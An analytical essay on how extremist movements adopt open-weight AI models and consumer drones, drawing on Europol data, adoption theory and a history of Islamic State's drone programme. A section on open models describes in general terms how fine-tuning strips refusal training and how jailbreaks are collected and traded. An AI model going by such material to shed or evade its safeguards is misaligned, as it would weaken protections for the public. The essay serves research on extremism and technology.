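# How Extremist Online Communities Adopt Open AI Models and Robots

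## The communities and the technologies

Violent extremists mostly use technology that other people developed for ordinary purposes. Islamic State flew hobby drones, far-right gun enthusiasts adopted desktop 3D printers, and nearly every movement uses commercial messaging apps. Products like these are called dual-use tools because they can serve both daily life and violence. Two newer kinds are becoming available to extremists, AI models that anyone can download and run in private and robots that a hobbyist can afford. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that terrorist organisations will rely far more on commercial models and open tools than on tools they build themselves, and that the effect will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. How quickly it accumulates depends a good deal on who adopts the tools, since a militia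 with a payroll does so differently from a fifteen-year-old with a phone.

### The actors

Jihadist groups fight to impose their own reading of Islamic law. The best known, Islamic State and al-Qaeda, have affiliates across Africa and Asia. Many more people support them online but have never met a commander. Jihadists still account for most of the terrorism recorded in the EU. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in the EU in 2025. Jihadists accounted for 24 of those attacks, five of the six deaths and 347 of the 486 terrorism arrests.

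Far-right accelerationists believe that liberal society is beyond reform and want to hasten its collapse, usually through attacks meant to provoke more attacks. Europol counted five right-wing attacks in 2025, four of which police foiled, and 43 arrests. Those figures cover the whole violent far right, not only accelerationists.

The nihilistic networks are harder to describe. The Com (short for "the Community") is a shifting collection of small online groups, many of whose members are minors. Europol distinguishes three branches: Cyber Com, which commits ransomware attacks and similar crimes; Extortion Com, which grooms and blackmails children, mostly girls, into sexual acts and self-harm; and Offline Com, which commits arson, stabbings and murders. 764 is a network within the Com that focuses on sexually extorting minors. People often use the two names interchangeably, but CNA's *764 and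 the Com* (2026) considers this a mistake because other parts of the Com behave quite differently and pose different threats to young people.

The FBI classes 764, No Lives Matter, Maniacs Murder Cult and the True Crime Community as nihilistic violent extremism. According to Lawfare, the case for a single label is that all of them do grave harm and their members mix in the same online spaces. Sources disagree about whether these people have particular goals. Argentino, in *Nihilistic Violent Extremism (NVE)*, writes that they have political, social or religious goals of a sort, which come mainly from hatred of society at large. Europol found that the Com has no dominant ideology and often no clear goal, and that its members are frequently motivated by status and recognition. If Europol is right, members who want status among their peers have a reason to try new tools and show them off.

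The Com also has skills that most extremist scenes lack. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) describes extremists in general as well behind cybercriminals in the sophistication and scale of their AI use. It describes the Com as a link between the two, because some members of successful hacking groups also belong to nihilistic ones. Neves's team at Moonshot, a company that monitors extremist spaces online, found people in those spaces selling other members AI-assisted tools for harassment and extortion.

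Anti-government movements are the last main type. Sovereign citizens, for instance, believe that some legal argument puts them outside the state's authority, and they usually resist it by filing homemade legal documents, refusing to pay taxes and arguing at length with judges. A minority of the wider anti-government scene is violent. Recorded Future's *Iran War’s Secondary Effects Shape 2026 US Violent Extremism* reports that assassinations and attempted assassinations of American officials and prominent figures by anti-government and anti-authority extremists have increased substantially since July 2025. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it has some commercial interest in reporting that threats are rising.

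Other analysts group these communities differently. Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky, in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), put incels and violent misogynists in their own category. They also found that movements used the same image generators for quite different purposes. Jihadist supporters preferred lions and horsemen, and mostly avoided gore and, for religious reasons, human faces. The extreme right made jokes and memes about mass murderers. Many individuals fit no category well. Europol describes young suspects who borrow from several doctrines and have little understanding of any of them.

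A group's organisation probably affects its uptake of tools more than its ideology does. A fringe community is a loose online network that shares an extreme ideology or a taste for violence, though most of its members never commit violence. It has almost no shared budget, relies on whatever skills its members bring, and keeps secrets poorly, because a network that recruits strangers will eventually recruit a researcher or a police officer. An armed group, such as Islamic State or Boko Haram, has members, commanders and usually territory. It can tax, pay specialists, and spend months on a workshop that produces nothing at first. Europol reports that Islamic State's branch in the Sahel considerably expanded its territory and numbers in 2025.

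Lone attackers have no crowd of helpers or paid staff, though many of them come out of a fringe community. They spend their own money and may tell nobody, which makes them hard to find but also leaves them with no one to ask for help. With so little support, they use mostly simple weapons. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 attacks that succeeded in the EU in 2025, nine of them with a blade and one each with a gun, a vehicle and an improvised incendiary device. An armed group's success with a piece of equipment is therefore weak evidence about what a lone attacker will do with it, and a chatbot that makes up for missing colleagues could matter more to the lone attacker than to the group.

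### Open-weight and hosted models

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. The model's weights, a file of billions of numbers, store what it has learned, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a hosted model keeps the file on its own computers, and customers send in their questions over the internet. If the developer publishes the file instead, the model is called open-weight, and nobody can recall the file afterwards.

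A model that has had only its initial training will help with more or less anything it knows about. Developers later use safety training to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the two main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it further to give answers like those rated highly. In adversarial training, developers collect trick requests that the model failed to refuse and train it to refuse them. Neither method is complete, and attackers keep finding new tricks. One crowd-sourced project gathered more than 60,000 that worked on leading models.

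A company that hosts its model can supplement safety training by screening questions and answers, keeping logs, flagging odd patterns and closing accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers of closed models rely on a combination of training, filters and enforced rules of use, and that none of these gives reliable assurance once people can alter a model and share it without limit. The filters and logs are on the developer's computers, so the only safeguard in a downloaded model is its safety training, which the person who downloads it can change.

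The usual way to change an open model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a small, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to handle its discharge notes. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and people already trade models stripped of their safeguards.

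Many people run open-weight models on computers they rent from a hosting company, a middle case that the two definitions tend to obscure. The hosting company, rather than the developer, then holds records and could refuse service, but it may not know what its customer is running.

Home computers used to have too little memory to run large models, but compression has made it possible. The most common form, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, often with only a modest loss in quality. Another form, distillation, trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one.

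Improvements in open-weight models are easiest to see when the hardware stays the same. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, whose memory stayed at 128 gigabytes throughout. Between May 2024 and May 2026, that model's score on a general index of AI ability rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months. The scores show clear improvement, but they can't support that rate because the index's points are not units of a measurable quantity. The research group Epoch AI did a similar comparison using a single top-end gaming graphics card, priced under $2,500 at the time. It found that the card could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI cautions that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely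 to have been tuned to the tests.

The gap is narrower when open-weight models of any size are included. From January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's own index. But the largest open-weight models need far more memory than any gaming card has, and few teenagers own the laptop in the comparison either.

### Robots, remote control and autonomy

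A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts physically on the world. A vacuum cleaner that maps a room and steers around the chairs is a robot, but a radio-controlled toy car is not, because it doesn't sense its surroundings or compute a response.

Under remote control, a person makes the decisions and the machine carries them out. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out part of a task without a human steering it. Most machines on sale combine remote control and autonomy. The pilot of a small camera drone chooses where it goes, while its electronics correct its balance many times a second, and many models will fly home unaided if the signal drops. A humanoid robot that folds laundry in a promotional video may be doing it alone, or an operator wearing a headset in the next room may be controlling it.

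Whether a machine is remotely controlled or autonomous affects how people can use it for violence. Remote control requires one operator per machine and a radio link, which a defender can jam and sometimes trace. Autonomy reduces both requirements and the skill a user needs. But the software has to handle rain, stairs and moving people, and a cheap machine may fail in a cluttered street.

### Four levels of adoption

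"Extremists are using AI" can mean almost anything, from a forum thread to a bombing. Four levels keep the meanings apart:

1. Talk. Members discuss a tool, recommend it or ask how it works.
2. Trial. Somebody tries it on a real task, once or a few times.
3. Routine use. It becomes part of how people in the movement ordinarily do things.
4. Use in an attack. Somebody uses it to plan, prepare or carry out violence.

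Neves's team monitored a chat in which Islamic State supporters asked one another for advice about AI models, which counts as talk. The same team watched sovereign citizens exchange prompts that got the desired answers from chatbots, so they had at least tried the technology. Some of them also split the cost of subscriptions, which suggests routine use, since people seldom do that for something they have tried only once. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, that they had begun using AI years before, which also looks like routine use. Macdonald and Czerwinsky cite Las Vegas, Palm Springs, Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge as cases of use in an attack.

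Extremists can skip levels or stay at one for years. A lone attacker can question a chatbot in the week of his attack even if no community he belongs to ever discussed the idea, and a movement can talk about a weapon for a decade without building it. Any estimate of adoption lag, the time between a tool's public release and its use by extremists, must therefore specify the level, because first use may come within weeks and routine use only after years. The levels also do not measure uplift, meaning what a person can do with the tool beyond what he could have done without it in the same time. An attacker who asks a chatbot for information available on the first page of a web search has reached the fourth level with almost no uplift.

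### Why the evidence is skewed

Arrests are the firmest evidence, but they are slow to appear. A suspect may have been active for years before police arrest him, and the contents of his computer often stay out of public view until a trial. Arrest counts also depend on police work and legal categories as much as on the threat. In the EU, attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025 while arrests rose from 449 to 486, and Europol warns against judging the danger by such totals. Its figures reflect how each country classifies its cases. Italy alone reported 11 of the 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks, which may reflect both the activity of Italian anarchists and the way Italian prosecutors classify cases.

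Fortune (2026) reported that Europol keeps no statistics on the nihilistic networks because definitions differ and the acts can be mistaken for ordinary crime. Fortune gave the example of a 16-year-old boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in 2025. Europol's table of terrorist attacks for that year does not include Finland.

Private use of a downloaded model leaves even less evidence. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium, followers of Islamic State's ideology, tried to make explosives for an attack on a public figure, and the police found them through their internet searches. If they had put the same questions to a model on their own computer, no search company or AI provider would have had anything to report. The misuse reports that AI companies publish also miss such use, because they can cover only what people do on the companies' own systems. The known cases will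 therefore overrepresent hosted chatbots.

Propaganda, by contrast, overstates how much extremists use these technologies. Europol reports that drones appeared regularly in extremist propaganda in 2025, but the most common method among the 45 attacks was stabbing, with 15, and the list of methods has no entry for drones (a bomb delivered by one would presumably count as a bombing). Movements advertise weapons they want their enemies to fear. Researchers who work from open channels pick up some of this exaggeration. They also miss more serious discussions, since users who go on to explicit material usually move to more private platforms. Outside commentary can also exaggerate. The CSIS paper repeats a complaint that claims about AI and terrorism often start from worst cases rather than demonstrated use.

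Failed attempts are the biggest gap in the data. Europol recorded three failed attacks in 2025, but that count leaves out attempts that ended before an attack. People who give up because a printer jams, a model gives confident but wrong answers, or they quickly lose interest appear in no dataset unless they are arrested for something else. Without these cases, researchers cannot tell what share of attempts succeed, and a new tool will look easier to use than it is.

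## Why extremists take up some tools and not others

Most explanations of why extremists adopt a technology are based on technologies they did adopt, so they also leave out failed attempts. Some focus on the tool, such as its price or how hard it is to use. Others focus on the group, such as whether its members have the skills or the inclination to change how they work. Both kinds explain some cases well and others badly.

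### Traits of the tool

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. Nuclear weapons and radar belonged to a closed revolution. They were expensive, secret and hard to develop, so states could restrict them. In an open revolution, anybody can buy the new technology, and hobbyists improve it alongside companies. Cronin thinks the late nineteenth century saw an open revolution and that another is under way now, largely because the United States government began sharing the research behind the internet and the microprocessor around 1993.

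Her main historical example is dynamite, a commercial product that anarchists and nationalists soon used for their own purposes. War on the Rocks, discussing her research, reports that the vast majority of 1,291 recorded bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This is only limited evidence that access drove adoption, because the same pattern would appear if factories and bombers both clustered in industrial regions, where the cities and newspapers were.

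The book *Power to the People* names ten traits that attract violent groups to a technology. Such a technology is accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, useful for several purposes, commercially available, customisable and mature. A mature technology is no longer at the cutting edge, and other people have already found most of its faults.

Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman drew up a similar list in 2007. They worked from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to reduce the opportunities for crime rather than reform the people who commit it. Under their acronym, MURDEROUS, a weapon appeals to terrorists if it is multi-purpose, undetectable, removable (easy to carry), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user.

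The two lists have 19 items between them and overlap a good deal. The items reduce to three traits: capability (what the tool can do), availability (how easily someone can get it and use it without being caught), and effect (what it achieves physically and in the minds of the people it is meant to frighten). Nobody has empirically validated either list, and the items in both are unweighted. Weights matter because most tools score well on some traits and badly on others. Without them, the lists can't be used to predict whether an attacker would give up a lot of destructive power for a little more reliability. Engelsberg Ideas' *Keeping it simple* finds no clear correlation between the cost or complexity of a terrorist method and its effectiveness.

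The parking timers used by the Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group of the late twentieth century, match the lists almost perfectly. In the 1970s the group discovered a Swiss clockwork timer, sold to remind drivers that their parking was about to run out, and often used it in time bombs. The timer was cheap, dependable, legal and small enough to fit in a pocket, and buying one would not have made a shopkeeper suspicious.

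The match is easier to see after extremists have adopted a tool, though. Thousands of household products are cheap, reliable and easy to carry, and nobody using the lists in 1970 could have picked out the parking timer. The lists are more useful for ruling tools out.

*More Bang for the Buck?*, from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, concludes that terrorists are likely to see quickly how new technologies could be useful. It lists four ways they could learn about technologies relevant to weapons of mass destruction: trial and error, a deliberate search, a demonstration by somebody else, or a "change agent" who promotes the idea. If recognition is quick, most of the delay in adopting a tool must come later, when people try to make it work.

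### The adoption curve

Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, divide that period into four stages:

1. Early adoption. The group tries a new consumer technology and mostly underperforms or fails.
2. Iteration. The companies that sell the technology improve it for their ordinary customers. The group gets the same improvements without paying for the research, and learns from practice as well.
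3. Breakthrough. The group's success rate rises markedly.
4. Competition. Governments and companies respond with countermeasures, and each side tries to stay ahead of the other.

Extremists' early use of a technology has been compared to a software firm releasing an imperfect product and fixing it once customers have it. Officials who see a clumsy first attempt may be wrong to conclude that the technology doesn't suit terrorists, because next year's model will be better for all users, including terrorists.

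Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues call the curve a frequently repeated pattern, not a law. Some groups do very well at first and then disappoint, and others never get beyond the early failures. These qualifications make the curve hard to refute, because a failed attempt can be either the first stage or the end of a group's efforts. The second stage is the easiest to test. If the consumer market supplies the improvements, tools without a consumer market should improve slowly or not at all in extremists' hands.

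The curve is based on two cases, one of which is the remotely guided plot. Anwar al-Awlaki, a Yemeni-American preacher in al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, had already used YouTube sermons and online magazines to encourage attacks abroad. Islamic State then assigned some members to find sympathisers on social media and coach them one at a time. They moved these conversations to apps with end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. The coaches did most of what a physical network used to do. They worked on a recruit's beliefs, helped choose the target and the date, gave technical advice and sometimes offered emotional support.

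The first coaches were careless about security, and police arrested a high proportion of their recruits. Later coaches did better. Governments then coordinated their response fairly quickly, and social media companies began removing accounts and content linked to the group.

Islamic State's use of messaging apps shows all four stages of the curve, but it isn't an independent test because the case was used to illustrate the curve. The lists of traits also fit, since messaging apps are free, simple and already on most people's phones. Neither the curve nor the lists explain why Islamic State got so much more out of these apps than other movements that also had them. The most likely reason is that it had a bureaucracy and could assign people to spend their days talking to strangers.

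Cryptocurrency is harder to explain using the lists of traits. It is commercially available, fairly easy to obtain and simple to carry across a border, so on those traits alone extremists should have switched to it quickly. But in 2019 Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues thought that its usefulness in some regions depended on whether people could spend it in ordinary transactions, and that its limitations would not be entirely overcome within five years.

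This claim held up reasonably well, although the words "not entirely" made it hard to disprove. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026) reported that some Islamic State provinces had adopted cryptocurrency, while low-tech methods such as cash couriers and hawala often persisted. Hawala is an informal system in which a customer pays a broker in one place and the broker's partner pays out the money in another.

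The lists are wrong here because they cover only the tool itself. A group that already has a trusted hawala broker gains little from a cryptocurrency that the local grocer won't accept. The partial uptake fits the adoption curve as a long second stage, but a boom or a collapse would have fit just as easily.

### What the group can manage

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz argues that a group needs both money and organisational capital to adopt an innovation. Organisational capital is the ability to change how the group recruits, trains and operates. Under this theory, which he calls adoption capacity theory, a wealthy group can still fail to adopt an innovation because it lacks organisational capital.

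Horowitz's test case is suicide bombing, which costs little but requires a group to reorganise heavily. A group that has trained its members to evade capture and resist interrogation must instead recruit people who will die in the attack, and replace them after each one. Research on business suggests that established firms are good at improving what they already do and bad at innovations that make their expertise obsolete. Horowitz expected the same of terrorist groups, so he predicted that older ones would be less likely to adopt suicide bombing.

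He began with 823 groups from a database covering 1968 to 2006. He excluded groups that had carried out only one attack or had never killed anyone, which left 233, of which 41 had used suicide bombing. He then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how different factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. In the simplest version, each additional year of a group's age lowered the odds of its adopting suicide bombing by about 6 per cent.

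Religion made a large difference. In the fuller model, a religiously motivated group no more than five years old had a 50 to 60 per cent probability of adopting. The probability fell to 27 per cent at fifteen years and below 1 per cent at fifty-one. For other groups, it was never above 7.5 per cent in the first five years, and age had no significant effect. A strong link to al-Qaeda also made adoption more likely. Horowitz infers that groups passed the necessary know-how to one another through religious networks.

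He measured a group's age as the years from its founding to 2006, regardless of when it adopted the tactic, so the measure mixes up being young with having been founded after suicide bombing became well known. He replies that even the early adopters tended to be young when they adopted it. In *The spread of military innovations*, Gilli and Gilli corrected what they saw as flaws in the research design and found that the case no longer supported the theory. They put more weight on the tactical incentive to overcome a technologically superior enemy. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they also argued that a group's size measures its flexibility better than age does.

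So the effect of age is unsettled, but the broader claim that some tools require too much of an organisation is easier to defend. The Provisional IRA was quick to use a parking timer, which let the bomber leave before the explosion. It never sent its own members on suicide attacks, although it did force other people to drive car bombs by threatening their families. Its criteria for a successful operation included the safety of its volunteers, which ruled out suicide attacks.

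Horowitz's theory can explain why the Provisionals adopted the timer, which improved an existing method, but not suicide bombing, which would have replaced it. The lists of traits can explain only the first decision. Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca offer a rival explanation for the second, arguing that the Provisionals feared losing public support if they killed too many civilians. Horowitz answers that the group could have aimed at well-defended targets, as the Tamil Tigers mostly did in Sri Lanka.

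According to FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), two other leading groups of the period, the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Basque group ETA, also failed to adopt suicide terrorism in the short to medium term. Of the three organisations, only the PLO ever did, through its Fatah faction, almost two decades after the tactic was introduced.

Al-Qaeda was young in the 1990s, but it had money and committed members. It still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shia group with which it had serious theological disagreements, before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998. The operatives went for tacit knowledge, the kind people acquire through practice and find hard to write down.

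A group can also lose tacit knowledge. Broekaert and Clarke write that Islamic State's vehicle bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. A fringe online community can quickly share a manual with thousands of people, but it has few ways to give them hands-on training.

In *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, Dass (2026) combines many of these factors in one model and applies it to the spread of drones. The internal factors are the group's goals, leaders, ideology, technical skills, and access to materials, which often depends on money and territory. The external factors are new developments that the group can copy, knowledge transfer between groups, and adversity, such as a much stronger enemy or a shortage of conventional weapons. Dass considers knowledge transfer the most important external factor.

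The model includes nearly every factor but gives none of them a weight, so almost any outcome fits it. This limits its use for forecasting, but it does help with the narrower question of what a particular programme depends on and what would happen if the programme lost it.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese religious movement with trained scientists among its members, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed more than a dozen people. Bale and Ackerman point out that Aum was the first non-state group to use a chemical warfare agent, though others had used toxic chemicals before. The death toll was small relative to the effort behind the attack. Aum also tried biological agents, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone.

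Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s. It may have developed workable chemical devices, but it has never shown a serious capability to use such weapons in operations. Islamic State got further with chemical weapons, but under unusual conditions. Dass notes that it developed most of its programme while it held territory and could use local facilities such as universities.

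These weapons are rare, as the lists of traits predict, because they are hard to obtain, complicated, unreliable and dangerous to the people making them. The adoption curve also helps explain their rarity. No company sells a consumer version that gets better each year, so adoption never reaches the second stage and a group has to make every improvement itself.

Neither explains why Aum and al-Qaeda kept trying for years when easier weapons were available. Dass's attention to leaders and goals is more helpful here, because a leader who wants a particular weapon badly enough can keep funding it long after the costs outweigh the likely benefits.

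The two groups don't fit Horowitz's argument well in one respect. Both had money and were fairly young, so if youth makes a group flexible, they should have done better. They were certainly willing to change, but they probably had no one to learn from. Al-Qaeda could learn about suicide bombing from Hezbollah, which had done it successfully, but no comparable group could show it how to run a chemical or biological programme.

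Governments often expected terrorists to take up more destructive tools than they did. Fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorist attacks could come from "a few key strokes on the computer". By May 2026 nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. The lists of traits do not explain this well, since many hacking tools are cheap, portable and easy to hide. One possible reason is that a crashed server frightens people less than a stabbing does. If so, a tool's effect deserves more weight than its availability.

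Extremists have usually adopted new communications technology faster than new weapons. They took early to mass newspapers, television and social media, but for attacks they have mostly relied on whatever was cheap and at hand. This is probably because an attacker whose weapon fails can be jailed or killed, while a bad propaganda video wastes only a few hours of work.

### Norms and legitimacy

Extremist movements sometimes hesitate to use cheap, easy and effective tools because using them would look bad. In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) explain adoption through affordances, the actions that a technology makes possible for a particular user. They argue that whether a user takes up one of these possibilities depends mainly on whether it suits the group's norms and on the user's estimate of its benefits, drawbacks and risks, given the user's goals and resources.

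They identify two social risks in machine-made propaganda. A legitimacy hazard arises when an ideologue or group passes off synthetic work as original and may lose authority if followers find out. Authenticity depletion happens more slowly, as a movement comes to rely so heavily on synthetic material that it seems hollow, even to people who never cared much about authority. The two would be hard to tell apart in practice because followers who drift away rarely explain why.

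Baele and Brace predicted that a group like Islamic State would use AI for secondary material, such as its supporters' social media posts, but not for religious rulings or poetry. Early events fit this prediction fairly well. Broekaert and Clarke found that unofficial supporters were the first to experiment with AI, in about 2023. In June 2025, a magazine from the group's Afghan branch declared AI a personal religious duty but soon withdrew the claim. Some researchers think it did so because other jihadists ridiculed the claim.

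Norms also help explain the older cases. The Provisional IRA's concern for its volunteers was a value as well as an operating rule, and Baele and Brace's approach would have predicted its reluctance to adopt suicide attacks without considering the group's age. Encrypted messaging didn't conflict with anyone's values, and it spread easily.

Extremists' norms about technology can be flexible. Broekaert and Clarke cite research showing that Salafi-jihadists, the current that includes al-Qaeda and Islamic State, generally regard technology as morally neutral, whoever developed it. Racially motivated extremists are more suspicious of technology companies and tend to prefer tools they build themselves. Dass adds that groups often adjust their doctrine once a technology has proved useful. Legitimacy therefore probably affects where in a movement a tool appears more than whether it appears at all.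 It should constrain the nihilistic networks even less, since they have no clerics to answer to.

### The trouble with studying successes

Robert Pape, a political scientist, studied groups that had used suicide bombing and concluded that foreign occupation was the main cause. When Horowitz added the groups that had not used it, nationalist or separatist motives, which he treated as a sign that a group felt occupied, no longer predicted adoption. The groups Pape studied may well have felt occupied, but so did many that he left out. The Provisional IRA and ETA, for example, had strong nationalist motives but did not adopt suicide bombing.

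The same criticism applies to much of the work on technology. The adoption curve rests on two detailed cases, and both ended in a breakthrough. Researchers could learn more about the second stage from a group that bought a promising product, waited for it to improve and gave up anyway.

In *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, Jackson and Frelinger (2007) drew a random sample of incidents from a terrorism database rather than choosing famous cases. They found that groups' technology strategies differed significantly, which is a good reason to distrust any single adoption curve or checklist for all extremists. However, a random sample of incidents still misses plans that never led to one.

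Horowitz's data also have a gap, because he left out 590 of his 823 groups for attacking only once or never killing anyone. This was sensible, since some of them may have existed only in press releases. But many of the other excluded groups were presumably small, short-lived and badly organised, which made them more like today's fringe communities and lone attackers than the Provisional IRA was.

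## Drones

The history of extremist drone use includes many failures, so it is less skewed towards successes than most histories. For about twenty years, groups that wanted armed drones achieved little with them. Islamic State then built an effective programme from shop-bought drones, and other armed groups followed at very different speeds. Lone supporters of jihadist groups in Europe and the United States have planned drone attacks since at least 2011, with very little success.

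### Early attempts

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) reports that Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda, the Afghan Taliban and the Colombian guerrilla army FARC sought or used commercial drones before 2017. Few of these efforts got beyond experiments.

Hezbollah made more progress because it had Iran's help. It also learned early what drones could do. In 1992 Israel used one to guide the airstrike that killed the group's leader, Abbas al-Musawi, and by 1997 Hezbollah was reportedly intercepting video from Israeli drones over southern Lebanon. It first flew its own drone, probably an Iranian model, into Israeli airspace in 2004. During the 2006 war it sent at least three more, and Israel shot them all down. Although Hezbollah was disciplined and had a state sponsor, it took about seven years to go from watching Israel's drones to flying its own, and its drones had still not hit a target by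 2006.

Hamas took longer to start using drones. An Israeli newspaper reported in 2003 that its members were discussing model-aircraft bombs online, and in 2005 Israel broke up a cell that was trying to import drone technology from the United Arab Emirates. Hamas finally flew at least two drones into Israel in 2014, and lost both. It used drones much more successfully on 7 October 2023, when it opened its attack with small commercial ones. It took this method from Islamic State rather than Iran.

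### Islamic State's programme

Islamic State had no state sponsor, but by the time it became interested in drones, it could buy usable ones in shops. Quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, reached the consumer market between about 2010 and 2013. The group was using drones for filming and reconnaissance by 2014 and, according to Dass, began using them for attacks in 2016. That October, a bomb the group had hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining the aircraft. Rassler counts this as the first time the group killed anyone with a drone.

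The programme then grew quickly. In the spring of 2017, during the battle for Mosul, Islamic State carried out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. An American general described a 24-hour period early that year when 70 drones flew and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped.

Military officials believed that the bombings killed more than a dozen people, a small number for so many attacks. Rassler puts the injured at dozens, but a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was treating at least ten victims a day. If he was even roughly right, the number of injured was far higher. Fear was probably the larger effect. One resident said that people could not leave the house without constantly checking the sky.

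Rassler attributes the programme's success partly to its simplicity. Fighters added cheap parts to ordinary quadcopters, and when they ran out of one material, they used another. He cites a description of the result as something a sophisticated high-school student could put together. Carrying out a hundred attacks a month also required a steady supply of aircraft.

Much of the public evidence about that supply comes from an American court case. In December 2015 federal agents arrested a man in Maryland who had received more than $8,000 from Islamic State operatives to carry out an attack. The money came from Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who had joined the group in Syria, and his older brother. Evidence at the trial also covered the brothers' purchases. They had set up several technology companies, five of them registered in Britain under variations of the name IBACS, with headquarters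 in Wales and an office in Dhaka. The companies sold IT and web services, and the brothers also used them as fronts to send money and equipment to Islamic State.

Between October 2014 and August 2015, Sujan bought drone parts, rocket parts and counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada. Several of them shipped the goods to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from a border crossing that Islamic State held. In one day, one company accepted twelve orders for the same batch of parts, worth more than $16,000 in total. The purchases appear to have been legal. They are the best-documented part of the IBACS network, but investigators believe that the group wanted this equipment mainly for a project to counter American drones, so they are less informative about the bombing campaign than their fame suggests.

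A drone strike killed Sujan on 10 December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates within days. According to Spanish police, his brother then rebuilt the business in Spain under another name, with the same suppliers and contacts. The new business focused on finished drones and parts for arming them. It lasted until September 2017, when police in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark arrested 13 people over two days.

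Islamic State almost certainly had drone buyers other than the brothers. Conflict Armament Research, which tracks weapons, traced nine of the group's drones to seven sellers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. None of these sellers was among the nine that supplied the brothers in 2014 and 2015. Together the two sets make up Rassler's total of at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. The full list of sellers was presumably longer, because nine drones are a tiny sample from a group that could fly 70 in a day.

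The group also needed its territory in Iraq and Syria, which gave it factories, machine tools, captured explosives and room to practise. It ran the programme like a government department, under a committee for military manufacturing. Pilots filled in a four-page form for each flight, with checklists and space for comments afterwards. Forms from 2015 had a box to tick for bombing, at least a year before the bombing campaign began. With these records, the group could compare results from different provinces and learn from its failures, which is difficult for an online network whose members don't know one another's names.

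The programme declined as fast as it had grown. In September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings of Islamic State drones, a large drop even though sightings and bombings are different measures. The arrests in Spain, Bangladesh and Denmark can't explain the decline, because they came on 22 and 23 September, when it was already well under way. The earlier arrests, in December 2015, came before the programme's peak and evidently did not prevent it.

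Islamic State had lost Mosul in July, however. Over the summer, American aircraft also destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools, and killed eight commanders who reportedly ran the supply. Jamming and the manufacturer's no-fly software may have contributed. This evidence suggests that losing territory and skilled people hurt the drone programme more than losing any one supplier.

### The spread to other armed groups

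Rassler expected others to copy the method, and some quickly did. In October 2017, a year after Islamic State's first killing by drone, Mexican police arrested four men with an armed drone in a state that several drug gangs were fighting over. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Syrian jihadist group that took Damascus in 2024, built a specialised drone brigade that drew heavily on Islamic State's example. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen did not adopt drones until mid-2023. Dass writes that its leader wanted to improve the group's image during a period of decline. According to Dass, the group obtained its drones with help from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that holds much of Yemen, despite serious ideological differences between the Houthis and al-Qaeda.

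Armed groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, were late to start using drones. In September 2023, Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate there, attacked a rival militia in central Mali with a quadcopter, but neither of its two bombs exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports, using data from the conflict monitor ACLED, that JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026. The total is 235 with attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist movement in northern Mali, and its predecessors.

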